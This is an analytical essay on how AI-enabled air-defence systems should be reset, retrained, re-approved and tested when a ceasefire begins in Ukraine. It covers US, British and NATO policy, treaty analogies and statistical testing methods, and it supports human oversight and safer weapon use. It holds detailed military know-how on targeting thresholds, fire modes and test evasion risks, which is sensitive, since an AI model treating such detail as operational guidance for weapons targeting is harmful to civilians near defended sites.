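Armies joining a force like the one planned for Ukraine would bring air defences they had bought, set up and approved for other purposes. For a truce, commanders can reset these systems by order, ask engineers to retrain the models inside them, or take them out of service. Manuals, policies and treaties describe what forces are supposed to do in each case. There is much less public information about what they have done, and most of it comes from American auditors.

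### Settings that change in minutes

In US and NATO practice, the commander responsible for an area's air defence sets the weapons control status and may delegate that power. The status can differ by zone and target type, so a crew might be "weapons tight" for aeroplanes and "weapons free" for drones. A subordinate commander may choose a stricter status for a unit but needs permission for a looser one. On the first day of a truce, any "weapons free" order for drones needs attention first, because observers and power companies also fly drones.

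US doctrine pairs the status with an air defence warning, which shows crews how likely an attack is. Red means an attack is imminent or under way, yellow that one is probable, and white that one is improbable. The warning serves as an official threat prior with three values. After a ceasefire, headquarters would normally change the warning because attacks have become rarer, and the status because a wrong shot has become more harmful. But three values are too coarse to separate some very different threat levels. "Improbable" could describe a base rate of one in 100 or one in 10,000, and that difference can decide whether a crew should fire at the objects that look most like attackers.

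Neither order changes how the computer classifies an object. "Weapons tight" lets crews fire at objects positively identified as hostile, and that identification may come from the same classifier used during the war. If the classifier labels a survey aircraft an attack drone, the crew may believe they have met the stricter standard. Crews also keep the right of self-defence under every status, which is why the Patriot crew could fire at the Tornado in 2003.

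In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it prepares the shot and waits for an operator to fire. Switching modes takes seconds, but a system may have separate settings for missile and aircraft targets, and somebody has to check all of them. The Patriot launcher that killed an F/A-18 pilot fired because one setting was still automatic. Semi-automatic mode gives the crew time to notice an error, but no better information.

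Better information has to come from the identification tables that crews load into their equipment. The tables contain IFF codes, encryption keys, the boundaries of safe routes and restricted areas, and the speeds and heights that friendly aircraft should keep. Codes and keys expire on a schedule, often daily, so forces already have a routine for distributing new ones. They could also use it to send units details of observer flights and reopened civil routes. Loading the tables takes minutes, but compiling the list and getting it to every unit takes longer. The routine can also fail, as it did for the Patriot battery that never loaded its Mode 1 codes.

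| Change | Time needed (rough estimates) | Effect on the learned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons control status or air defence warning | Minutes, if the message reaches every crew | None |
| Automatic or semi-automatic mode | Seconds | None |
| IFF codes, routes and zones | Minutes to load, hours or days to compile and distribute | None, unless the model uses them as inputs |
| Decision threshold | Minutes | None, but fewer objects set off an alarm |
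| Correction for the new base rate | Minutes to enter, days or weeks to estimate the rate | None, but every score changes |
| Retraining | Probably weeks or months | New weights |

A crew may also learn of a ceasefire while its missile is in the air. It then needs an order to "hold fire", which in US air-defence terms requires the crew to stop missiles already in flight from hitting, if it can. An order to "cease engagement" would let them continue.

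### From new data to a new model

Retraining becomes necessary when a truce brings harmless objects that the old data lacked. The work has seven steps.

1. Collect recordings from the truce sector, including objects that nobody found suspicious.
2. Label each object, if possible from a flight plan or a landing site.
3. Train the model on the new examples together with the old ones.
4. Test the new model for lost abilities by running it on recorded wartime attacks.
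5. Obtain approval from whoever is responsible for the weapon's safety.
6. Distribute the new version and confirm that every battery is running it.
7. Keep the old version ready, together with its settings.

Engineers who skip the old examples in the third step risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new material loses what it had learned before. Nobody would notice the loss in a quiet sector. Suppose the old model misses 20 of 2,000 recorded attack drones and the new one misses 60 but raises far fewer false alarms on truce traffic. Whether the new model is better depends on how a commander weighs missed attacks against false alarms, so both the commander and the engineers should see the test result.

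The distribution of software updates matters because neighbouring batteries running different versions may score the same aircraft differently. A headquarters that sees both scores can't tell whether the sensors or the software caused the difference unless each score carries a version number.

Each model must keep its own settings. In a truce, a threshold of 0.83 chosen for the new model's corrected scores would be far too low for the old model's raw scores. If the war resumes, the crew has to restore the old weights, threat prior and threshold together.

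American policy covers parts of this sequence. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to confirm that the algorithms of AI weapons can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". After a system passes its first operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can order that data be collected from its use, and any later change requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming, which is a serious omission for a truce that may last only weeks, and it doesn't mention keeping an old version of the software.

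Ukraine's training platforms show that an army can collect and label data and train models on a large scale during a war. No army appears to have published a record of taking a weapon through all seven steps after a ceasefire.

### Whether a truce requires new approval

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator can override. Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before it enters service. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

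Peacekeeping could count as a new mission in a new environment even if the algorithm stays the same. But the rule applies to modified versions and variants, and a lawyer could argue that a battery with unchanged software is neither. Commanders also have a separate duty to use each system in ways consistent with its testing and approval, which narrows this gap.

Most air defences are exempt from the senior review. The Department of Defense directive exempts supervised systems that defend staffed installations, crewed ships and vehicles against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption may not cover a battery that guards a town, since a town is not obviously an "installation". The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, and jammers that apply only non-lethal force to equipment.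 It does not cover forecasting software, which is not a weapon.

The exemption depends on how a force uses the system. Commanders may not employ an exempt weapon outside these limits without specific approval, so an automatic gun moved from defending a base to watching people in a buffer zone would need the senior review even if its software stayed the same. It would not need the review if it stayed at the base when the truce began. The most likely case is a battery that stays in place while the traffic around it changes, and this probably would not trigger the review either.

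The testing rules also apply to exempt systems. The service that owns a weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests to ensure that it still avoids unintended engagements. A ceasefire is such a change, but the rules set no deadline for the extra tests and don't require the service to take the weapon out of automatic mode in the meantime. The stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the rules give no figure, and a level that a commander accepts under nightly attack may be too high a week into a truce.

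The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver would help a force whose truce was collapsing, although the force might not need one to restore its wartime model, which the earlier approval would still cover. Where the review applies, going back to the wartime model is therefore easier than introducing one for the truce, so a busy unit has a reason to leave the wartime model in place.

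Britain and NATO rely more on general duties. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes named senior officers responsible for managing an AI system's risks throughout its life. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for explicit, well-defined use cases and for testing within those use cases throughout a system's life. NATO leaves certification largely to its members, so a multinational force could contain batteries of the same type with different approvals.

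| Policy | What it requires | Does a change of mission alone trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US senior review | Approval by three senior officials | Yes, if the new use leaves an exemption; arguable if nobody has modified the system |
| US testing rules | Monitoring, then more tests if needed | Yes, if the new surroundings could lead to unintended engagements |
| JSP 936 | Management of risk throughout the system's life | Probably, because the risks depend on the intended use |
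| NATO principles | Testing within defined use cases | By implication, but NATO does not approve national weapons |

### The American revision of 2026

The US rules are under revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this gives the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the new version should tighten the definitions, because officials and critics use "autonomous weapons" in several incompatible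 senses. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may not remain in force for long.

A yearly review suits changes in technology, but a ceasefire can begin at any time. The monitoring rule therefore matters more for recalibration than the review cycle, and a new version could improve it by naming who has to act and how soon. The memorandum usefully defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A truce would be a good test of this for any weapon tuned for war. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days.

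In a letter to the Pentagon about the revision, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department balances rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries want to use such incidents to make allies withdraw basing and overflight rights. The danger would be greater during a truce. Peacekeepers also depend on consent, so an opponent could gain more by provoking one wrong shot than by destroying the battery.

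### What auditors found

The Pentagon has had trouble keeping up with its existing rules. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI plan, but GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials say that AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition, the function most directly affected by a change in traffic.

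Independent testing is also limited. The Pentagon's operational test office sets the standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The other projects may still have been tested, since the armed services run their own tests, and many may involve no autonomy. Even so, the figures suggest that the office would struggle to retest many systems in the first weeks of a ceasefire.

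In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval may bring weapons into service before testers know how the weapons respond to harmless traffic. It could also get a corrected model to the batteries sooner, if the department approves updates as quickly.

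### Who may change the software

An army can carry out the seven steps only if it has access to the data and the right to change the model, and both usually depend on its contract with the supplier. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divide military procurement into six phases, from assessing needs to a final review. They call the contracting stage a critical opportunity because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. They recommend that governments publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, and keep the ability to check suppliers' claims independently.

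An error rate in a contract means little without the base rate of real threats if the system may serve in a truce. A supplier could truthfully promise that 99% of alarms will be right on wartime data, even though nearly all of the same detector's alarms would be wrong in a truce. The buyer would do better to ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the share of each class in the training set, which is needed to correct the scores. The buyer would also need permission to adjust thresholds and threat priors, retrain the model on its own recordings, and keep earlier versions.

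Suppliers may be unable to grant all of this. A company that trained its model on Avengers Labs could not hand over the Ukrainian recordings, because the platform does not let companies download them. The buyer would have to send new recordings to Ukraine for retraining, or settle for rescaling. Goussac and Boulanin also had trouble establishing how governments build their commitments on responsible AI into faster procurement, so it is unclear how many existing contracts cover any of these points.

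The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum came about three months after the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert describes that dispute in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

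Such a clause protects a battery from an update that changes its behaviour overnight. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous error during a truce can't simply correct it on every launcher, and the government needs people who can judge the correction quickly. For a foreign buyer of an American system, each update may involve three parties. The memorandum doesn't cover how such a buyer would get an update.

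### Legal reviews, and systems that change after activation

A retrained weapon may also need a new legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed services acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

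The treaty doesn't specify how much an update must change a weapon before it counts as new. A model retrained to recognise crop-sprayers still performs the same function, so a reviewer might reasonably treat the update as routine maintenance. An update that lets the model select people as targets adds a function and is harder to treat that way. A ceasefire by itself doesn't change the weapon and usually doesn't change the method of warfare, so Article 36 gives little reason to review a system again just because attacks have become rare.

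There is still an argument for a second review. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective. Whether a detector that fires on its own alarms can reliably hit such objectives depends on its surroundings. The detector in the running example would fire almost only at attackers in the wartime month and almost only at harmless objects in the truce, so approving it for war does not settle whether it is lawful in a truce. A lawyer could object that the rule concerns a weapon's nature, and that misuse of a lawful weapon falls under the separate rules on attacks, which commanders must follow every time they fire.

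*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is mainly about the loss of human control over the use of force. It discusses weapons that function in opaque ways, for example because machine learning can change how they work after activation. Users cannot understand or predict what such weapons will do, which "potentially renders them indiscriminate by nature". The ICRC, which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable weapons of this kind and autonomous weapons that target people.

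The objection to unpredictable systems doesn't apply to every form of retraining. If engineers train a new version away from the battery, test it and install it with fixed weights, its functioning does not change after activation. A system that updated its own threat prior from each night's tracks would be closer to what the ICRC opposes. It might adapt to a truce faster than any approval process could. But if it counted false alarms as attackers, it could also become more dangerous every night without anyone noticing. As a middle course, the software could propose a new prior and an officer could decide whether to adopt it.

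The ICRC also holds that commanders must take account of all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. A truce under negotiation and the return of civilian traffic after it begins are both foreseeable. For a missile battery, the interval can last months if the crew switches on automatic mode during the war and never reconsiders it. The ICRC would limit how long, over how wide an area and in what situations autonomous weapons may operate. It would also allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a condition that batteries near a reopened airport could hardly meet.

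These are the ICRC's proposals and its reading of the law, which several military powers do not share. The paper does not cover law enforcement, which may include some of what peacekeepers do when they are not a party to the fighting.

### Duties that begin when hostilities end

Treaties contain more rules about what must happen to mines after the fighting than about any other weapon. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Under Article 5, the parties undertake "to do their utmost to remove the mines which they have laid" when the war ends. A state that laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast must report their positions, and each side then clears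 its own waters. The convention binds belligerents only if all of them have joined it.

Amended Protocol II, from 1996, covers landmines and booby-traps, including those used in civil wars. Article 10 requires that, "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities", mines and minefields be "cleared, removed, destroyed or maintained". The party in control of an area is responsible for this work there, and a party that has lost control of an area it mined must help with information and resources. Article 12 adds duties towards peacekeepers, such as telling the head of a mission where the known minefields are.

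The difference in timing matters for a ceasefire because "the close of the war" may never come under an armistice like Korea's, even though active hostilities there ceased in 1953. A rule for autonomous weapons would therefore cover a long truce if it used the 1996 wording, but not if it used the 1907 wording. Even under the 1996 wording, the parties could still argue about whether occasional drone attacks amount to active hostilities.

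Amended Protocol II also limits how many mines may go on working. For anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it when a component such as a battery permanently runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines failed to destroy themselves, the back-up would have to disable at least 99 of them. None of the American, British or NATO policies described above sets a comparable limit for an autonomous weapon.

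These treaties do not govern AI systems and are only analogies for them. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, which does not describe a missile battery. The reasons behind the rules also apply only partly. A mine remains dangerous because its owners have left and a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier, while a battery has a crew that can switch it off. The comparison is closest for an armed sentry or a battery that its crew has left in automatic mode.

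Governments disagree about how much weight mines deserve as a precedent, partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and treats the law on mines as a model for further rules. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines from its scope.

Wartime software settings could work like self-deactivating mines, expiring after a fixed number of days unless a commander renewed them. This would force someone to reconsider the firing mode and how likely the system assumes a contact is to be hostile. An air-defence battery that shut down like an expired mine would leave people undefended, so its settings would have to fall back to human approval for each shot. An opponent who learned the expiry date could time an attack for the confusion around it, so the dates would need to be secret and differ between batteries.

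### Switching off, storing and selling

Some peace agreements avoid the calibration problem by requiring forces to turn off their air defences. The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, required the former warring parties to shut down their air-defence and fire-control radars within 72 hours after a NATO-led force took over. The radars had to stay off unless the force's commander authorised their use. This removed the risk of a radar operator mistaking an observer's helicopter for a raid, but also meant the radars couldn't provide warning of a real one. The parties could accept that because a strong outside force controlled the airspace. European governments do not plan the same arrangement for Ukraine.

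Another advantage of physical measures is that enemies can check them. An observer can see that a launcher is empty or that a gun is in a depot. To check a decision threshold, the observer would need access to software that no army wants to show its opponent, and a crew could change the threshold back after the visit. Recalibration therefore mainly helps an army prevent its own mistakes and can do little to reassure the other side.

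Even weapons in storage need repeated checks. The 2014 and 2015 agreements for eastern Ukraine required both sides to withdraw heavy weapons from the contact line, and OSCE monitors visited storage sites to count them. Their reports regularly listed weapons as missing. Records that document both a requirement and its breach are rare in this subject.

Storage can also preserve outdated assumptions. When a crew takes a battery out of a depot after two years, its IFF keys will have expired and must be replaced. The model's threat prior and threshold don't expire, so unless the reactivation checklist includes them, the battery will return to service with new keys but with assumptions from the last month of the war.

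A resold weapon carries these assumptions to a country where they may never have been right. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon approves foreign sales of autonomous weapons through its existing procedures for technology security and the disclosure of secrets. Those procedures protect American technology, and the directive does not add a duty to tell the buyer what mix of objects the model was trained on. A seller could provide each object type's share of the training data and the model's error rates without revealing the recordings. A similar issue could arise inside the US government, because the White House memorandum orders joint exchanges of AI data and models, through which a model from one theatre could quickly reach another.

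Retiring a trained model is harder than retiring a launcher, because copies may remain with the supplier, on test computers and in spare equipment. Deleting every copy would also be unwise, because investigators need the exact version that was running to replay a disputed shot, as Fogarty's team did with the Aegis tapes, and the army may need it again if the war resumes. The wartime recordings are also worth keeping, since they contain nearly all the labelled attackers. It is more practical to withdraw a version's permission to control a weapon and keep an archived copy, with a record of where its data came from and the conditions it was approved for.

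### Armed sentries on the Korean armistice line

South Korea has guarded a mostly quiet armistice line for more than 70 years, and its armed sentry systems are often cited as the first autonomous weapons on such a line. Samsung Techwin presented the best known, the SGR-A1, in 2006. It combined cameras and heat sensors with a machine gun, and could challenge an intruder by voice and ask for a password. According to press reports in 2010, the army installed a very small number for a trial at a guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip between the two Koreas. A company spokesman said at the time that the sentries could detect people automatically but not fire at them automatically.

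There is public evidence of a development programme and a trial, but not of how many sentries the army kept, where it put them or which modes the software allowed. That evidence doesn't support later accounts, which often describe a border lined with robots that shoot on their own. A second company, DoDAAM, built a larger gun turret called the Super aEgis II and sold it mainly to customers in the Gulf. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator had to enter a password before the turret could shoot.

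Hardly anyone has permission to be in the zone apart from patrols and the residents of a small village on the southern side, so nearly everyone else a sentry detects is an intruder. But an intruder may well be a defector, which makes automatic identification harder than it looks. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the fences undetected by sensors or guards and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. If a gun set to fire at every intruder had detected him, it would have killed a harmless man.

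In such a place, a detector can be almost perfect at finding people, yet few of its alarms may be correct if it is used to identify attackers. The voice challenge addressed this better than a more accurate camera could, because it let the person provide evidence. No public document shows that South Korea recalibrated a learned model for the armistice. Recalibration was less urgent because a soldier made the decision to fire, although a tired soldier who expects infiltrators also has a threat prior.

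### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes Amended Protocol II. A new round of talks with 128 states began in Geneva in March 2026. Hiebert explains that the negotiators' three-year mandate ended in September, and a review conference in November was to decide what to do with their draft text.

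Whatever the conference decided, no new protocol could be in force in December 2026. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound by it, and then only for those states. There is therefore still no treaty specific to autonomous weapons that limits how long they may stay active, requires their deactivation after a ceasefire, or requires a new assessment when the surroundings change. The negotiators' 2023 report lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to comply with existing law, but it is not binding.

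Agreement outside the UN has weakened as well. At a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a declaration meant to put earlier principles into practice. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused. Hiebert wants middle powers to go ahead with their own code of conduct. Since several of them could contribute troops to a force in Ukraine, they could start with a shared rule on who must re-examine automatic modes and threat priors when a ceasefire begins. Without waiting for a treaty, the parties to a ceasefire could also write limits on automatic fire into its terms, as the Dayton negotiators did with radars.

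## What should be verified before a system serves in a ceasefire

Whoever re-examines a system's automatic modes needs to know what to check. An army can test five narrow claims about a recalibrated system, but "safe for the truce" is too vague to test. The percentages in the table are examples, and a commander may need stricter ones.

| Claim | What counts as one trial | Trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
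| --- | --- | --- |
| The system would fire at fewer than one in 1,000 harmless objects | One harmless object passing the battery | About 3,000 |
| It engages at least 95% of attackers | One attack run | 59 |
| Its scores match how often objects turn out to be attackers at the new base rate | A group of identified objects with similar scores | No single number, since it depends on the group |
| It refers at least 95% of unfamiliar kinds of object to a person | One kind of object, however many pictures of it exist | 59 |
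| Operators stop at least 95% of wrong shots in time | One unannounced drill | 59 |

### How many clean trials are enough

If a system wrongly engages a share p of harmless objects, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to the base rate, so if observers identify 3,000 objects in a row and all are harmless, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below one in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. For a rate of one in 1,000, the documentation of the Python package `reliability` gives the exact number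 of trials as 2,995.

An error rate below one in 1,000 is a weak guarantee for a truce. A battery that tracks 10,000 harmless objects a month could have a rate just under this limit and still fire wrongly about ten times a month. For a 90% chance of a year without a wrongful engagement, the rate would have to be below about one in 1.1 million. Showing that would take about 3.4 million encounters without an error, or 28 years of the battery's traffic. If one error occurs during testing, the number of trials needed rises by more than half, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

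Detection takes far fewer trials because the standard is lower. Jose (2023) gives the formula n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of consecutive successes required, C the confidence and R the success rate to be shown. With C and R both at 95%, n is 59. A system that detects exactly 95% of attackers would pass 59 trials in a row only about 5% of the time. In a truce where one object in 10,000 is an attacker, there would be one attacker a month, so 59 trials would take almost five years.

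The 59-trial test also rejects many good systems. One that detects 99% of attackers has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 trials. Testers can instead plan 93 trials and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence and passes the 99% system about three times in four. But they have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with 59 trials and extend the test to 93 only after a miss, a system that detects just 95% of attackers has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

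### Why 3,000 encounters may count as 144

These formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the chance of an error stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes for the rule of three. Air traffic seldom fits either assumption. The same survey drone may pass a battery every morning on the same route. If the classifier identifies the drone correctly on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second flight adds little evidence.

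Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If 3,000 encounters come from 30 aircraft that each pass 100 times, and results for the same aircraft have a correlation of 0.2, the correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. That leaves the equivalent of about 144 independent trials, which, with no errors seen, support only an error rate below one in 48. The 0.2 is an invented figure, and testers who have seen no errors can't measure the real correlation, so they should report how many different aircraft, routes and days the trials covered as well as the total number of encounters.

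The 3,000 objects may also include very few of some kinds of aircraft. If only ten were ambulance helicopters and the system wrongly engaged none of them, its wrongful-engagement rate for ambulance helicopters could still be as high as 26%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating the same test conditions does not adequately characterise a system, and it puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action in the billions to trillions. No army can test them all, so which cases it tests matters more than how many.

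Such statistics are most misleading about faults that affect every track at once, like those on the Gettysburg. A thousand error-free encounters with IFF working are no evidence of how the defence system will perform when IFF fails. Testers should therefore repeat part of each trial with IFF switched off, the data link down and the list of friendly flights out of date.

### Testing scores, strange objects and operators

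At the new base rate, hardly any object should score above the firing threshold, so there will be few high scores to check. A cruder check is to add up the corrected scores for a month. If the scores are right, the total should be close to the number of attackers. A total of 40 when observers confirm one attacker means the scores are far too high. A total of three with one confirmed attacker is weak evidence of a fault, since even with correct scores there would be one attacker or none about 20% of the time. If the same pattern lasted six months, giving a total of 18 and six attackers, the evidence would be much stronger, since correct scores would coincide with six or fewer attackers only about once in 1,000 times.

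The monthly total can be right even when individual scores are wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas calibrate scores by grouping objects with similar scores into bins and comparing each bin's score with the share of its objects that belong to the class. A battery could use reweighted wartime records to check the highest scores and truce traffic to check the low ones, as long as attackers still behave as they did in the war.

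Developers must not know in advance which unfamiliar objects their system will be tested on. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that the testers withhold from the developers. The set must include both familiar examples and examples unlike the training data. For a truce, testers could add an observer mission's aircraft, a weather balloon and a drone carrying medical samples. When the system can't identify an object, it should usually ask a person. A hundred pictures of the same balloon count as one kind of object, so 59 successes require 59 kinds, which may be hard to find.

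Tests should also cover unfamiliar events. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a hypothetical AI weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire or recommends doing so. They also argue that a model tuned repeatedly for one test area may perform worse elsewhere, even in environments its training data covered. A battery that has passed its tests in one sector should therefore repeat some of them when it moves to another.

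Testers following the manual also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. In a useful drill, the supervisor disconnects the launcher and adds an artificial friendly aircraft to the live display, and the system recommends or begins an engagement. The operator passes by stopping the engagement before the missile would have hit. Announcing the drills or running them every few minutes would make the crew look better than it is, because people find more errors when they expect them. Fifty-nine drills spread over several crews and some months would be more realistic, although a crew that starts to suspect every odd track is a drill might hesitate during a real attack.

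### What each kind of test can contribute

Replay is the only practical way to reach millions of encounters. Engineers feed recorded sensor data through the new software and see what it would have done. Ten radars that each record 1,000 harmless objects a day would collect three million in 300 days. The recordings have to be raw data from the same type of radar, since the positions that airliners broadcast don't show how an aircraft appeared on the battery's radar. Any Ukrainian recordings of normal civil traffic would date from before the 2022 airspace closure, and recordings from Poland or Romania would contain different routes and terrain. Replayed aircraft also can't answer a new IFF query or turn away after a radio warning. Engineers can test for missed attacks by replaying wartime raids, provided they leave out any that they used for training.

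Simulation is better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. It lets testers create combinations of events that would be too rare or dangerous to test in flight, such as a raid that arrives behind an airliner during a radar fault. But Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that simulators cannot fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle, and that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset covering every aspect of a military environment. A million simulated successes show how the system performs under the conditions the simulator's programmers imagined, so they can't support a real-world failure rate of three in a million.

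Structured analysis can find failures even earlier. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team traced how each command could become unsafe if it came too early, too late or not at all. It found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the software and people, and changed the test procedures in 49 ways as a result. The method does not produce an error rate, and its results depend on who takes part, but it suits the move from war to truce, when orders, settings and responsibilities all change within days.

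In staged flights, testers know exactly what each object is. They can fly a light aircraft, a survey drone and a replica attack drone past the real radar with real interference. Sixty attack runs are affordable, but 3,000 flights by different harmless aircraft probably are not. The attack runs should vary in height, direction and weather, because repeating the same run adds little evidence. Testers should fly them well away from the ceasefire line so that the other side does not mistake a practice attack for a real one.

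Shadow mode is the test closest to the real task, because the system monitors live traffic during the truce and records each shot it would have fired. The main difficulty is identifying the targets. Suppose the system would have fired at four of 3,000 objects, and observers identify one as a crop-sprayer but never identify the other three. Between one and four of the engagements would then have been wrongful, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of wrongful engagements is between about one in 630 and one in 330. Testers who leave out the unidentified objects will report the lower rate, even though those objects are the most likely to cause trouble.

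An army can save effort by running the wartime and truce versions on the same traffic and first identifying the objects on which they disagree. The Department of Defense manual lists a similar technique, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault, though here many disagreements would be intended. This check would miss objects that both versions misjudge, so investigators should also identify a random sample of those on which the versions agree.

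A shadow trial, however long, doesn't show how people would respond to an armed system. Pilots may avoid a battery they know is armed, and an opponent has little reason to probe a system that can't shoot.

### Watching for drift after release

Traffic will keep changing after the trial. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense officials who approve a system for service must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use. The simplest measure for a battery is the share of objects that set off an alarm. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 23 alarms a week, give or take five. A doubling of that rate would stand out within a week, but a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about nine months to stand out clearly. An error of that size would make the estimated base rate eleven times too high.

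Engineers should also track the spread of scores, the number of objects unlike anything in the training data, and how often operators reject a recommendation. A fall in rejections could mean that the system has improved or that operators have stopped checking, and engineers can tell which only from the drills.

A rise in alarms could mean that light aircraft are flying again or that an opponent is preparing a raid. Software that automatically lowered its prior probability of a threat would be right if the alarms came from light aircraft, but dangerous if a raid was coming. The test manual calls for fielded systems that can return to earlier versions or safer modes if they perform poorly. In a truce, however, the earlier version may be the wartime one, which is more likely to shoot at civilians. The fallback should therefore be to keep the truce model running and require human approval for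 every shot until someone has found the cause of the problem.

### A staged return to automatic fire

The following procedure is a proposal based on this evidence. No force is known to use it, and its figures are starting points that nobody has tested in a ceasefire.

| Stage | What the system may do | Conditions for advancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Weapon disconnected from the model | Track, score and record, while the crew defends the site by other means | 3,000 identified harmless encounters with no wrongful shot, covering every expected kind of traffic; 59 of 59 varied attack runs detected in replay or staged flights |
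| 2. Human approval for every shot | Recommend an engagement and prepare it | 59 of 59 unannounced drills passed across all crews; a working link to the list of friendly flights; no unexplained drift for three months |
| 3. Limited automatic fire | Fire at one narrowly defined threat, in a fixed area and for a fixed time | A commander renews the permission regularly, and each new kind of target needs its own trial |

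The site still needs a defence during the first stage. The crew can aim and fire the weapon by hand, or a neighbouring battery can cover the area. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for either, so a battery facing that threat could keep automatic fire against ballistic missiles from the first day if a second radar had to confirm the track. This rule might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, which began when one radar falsely showed a missile.

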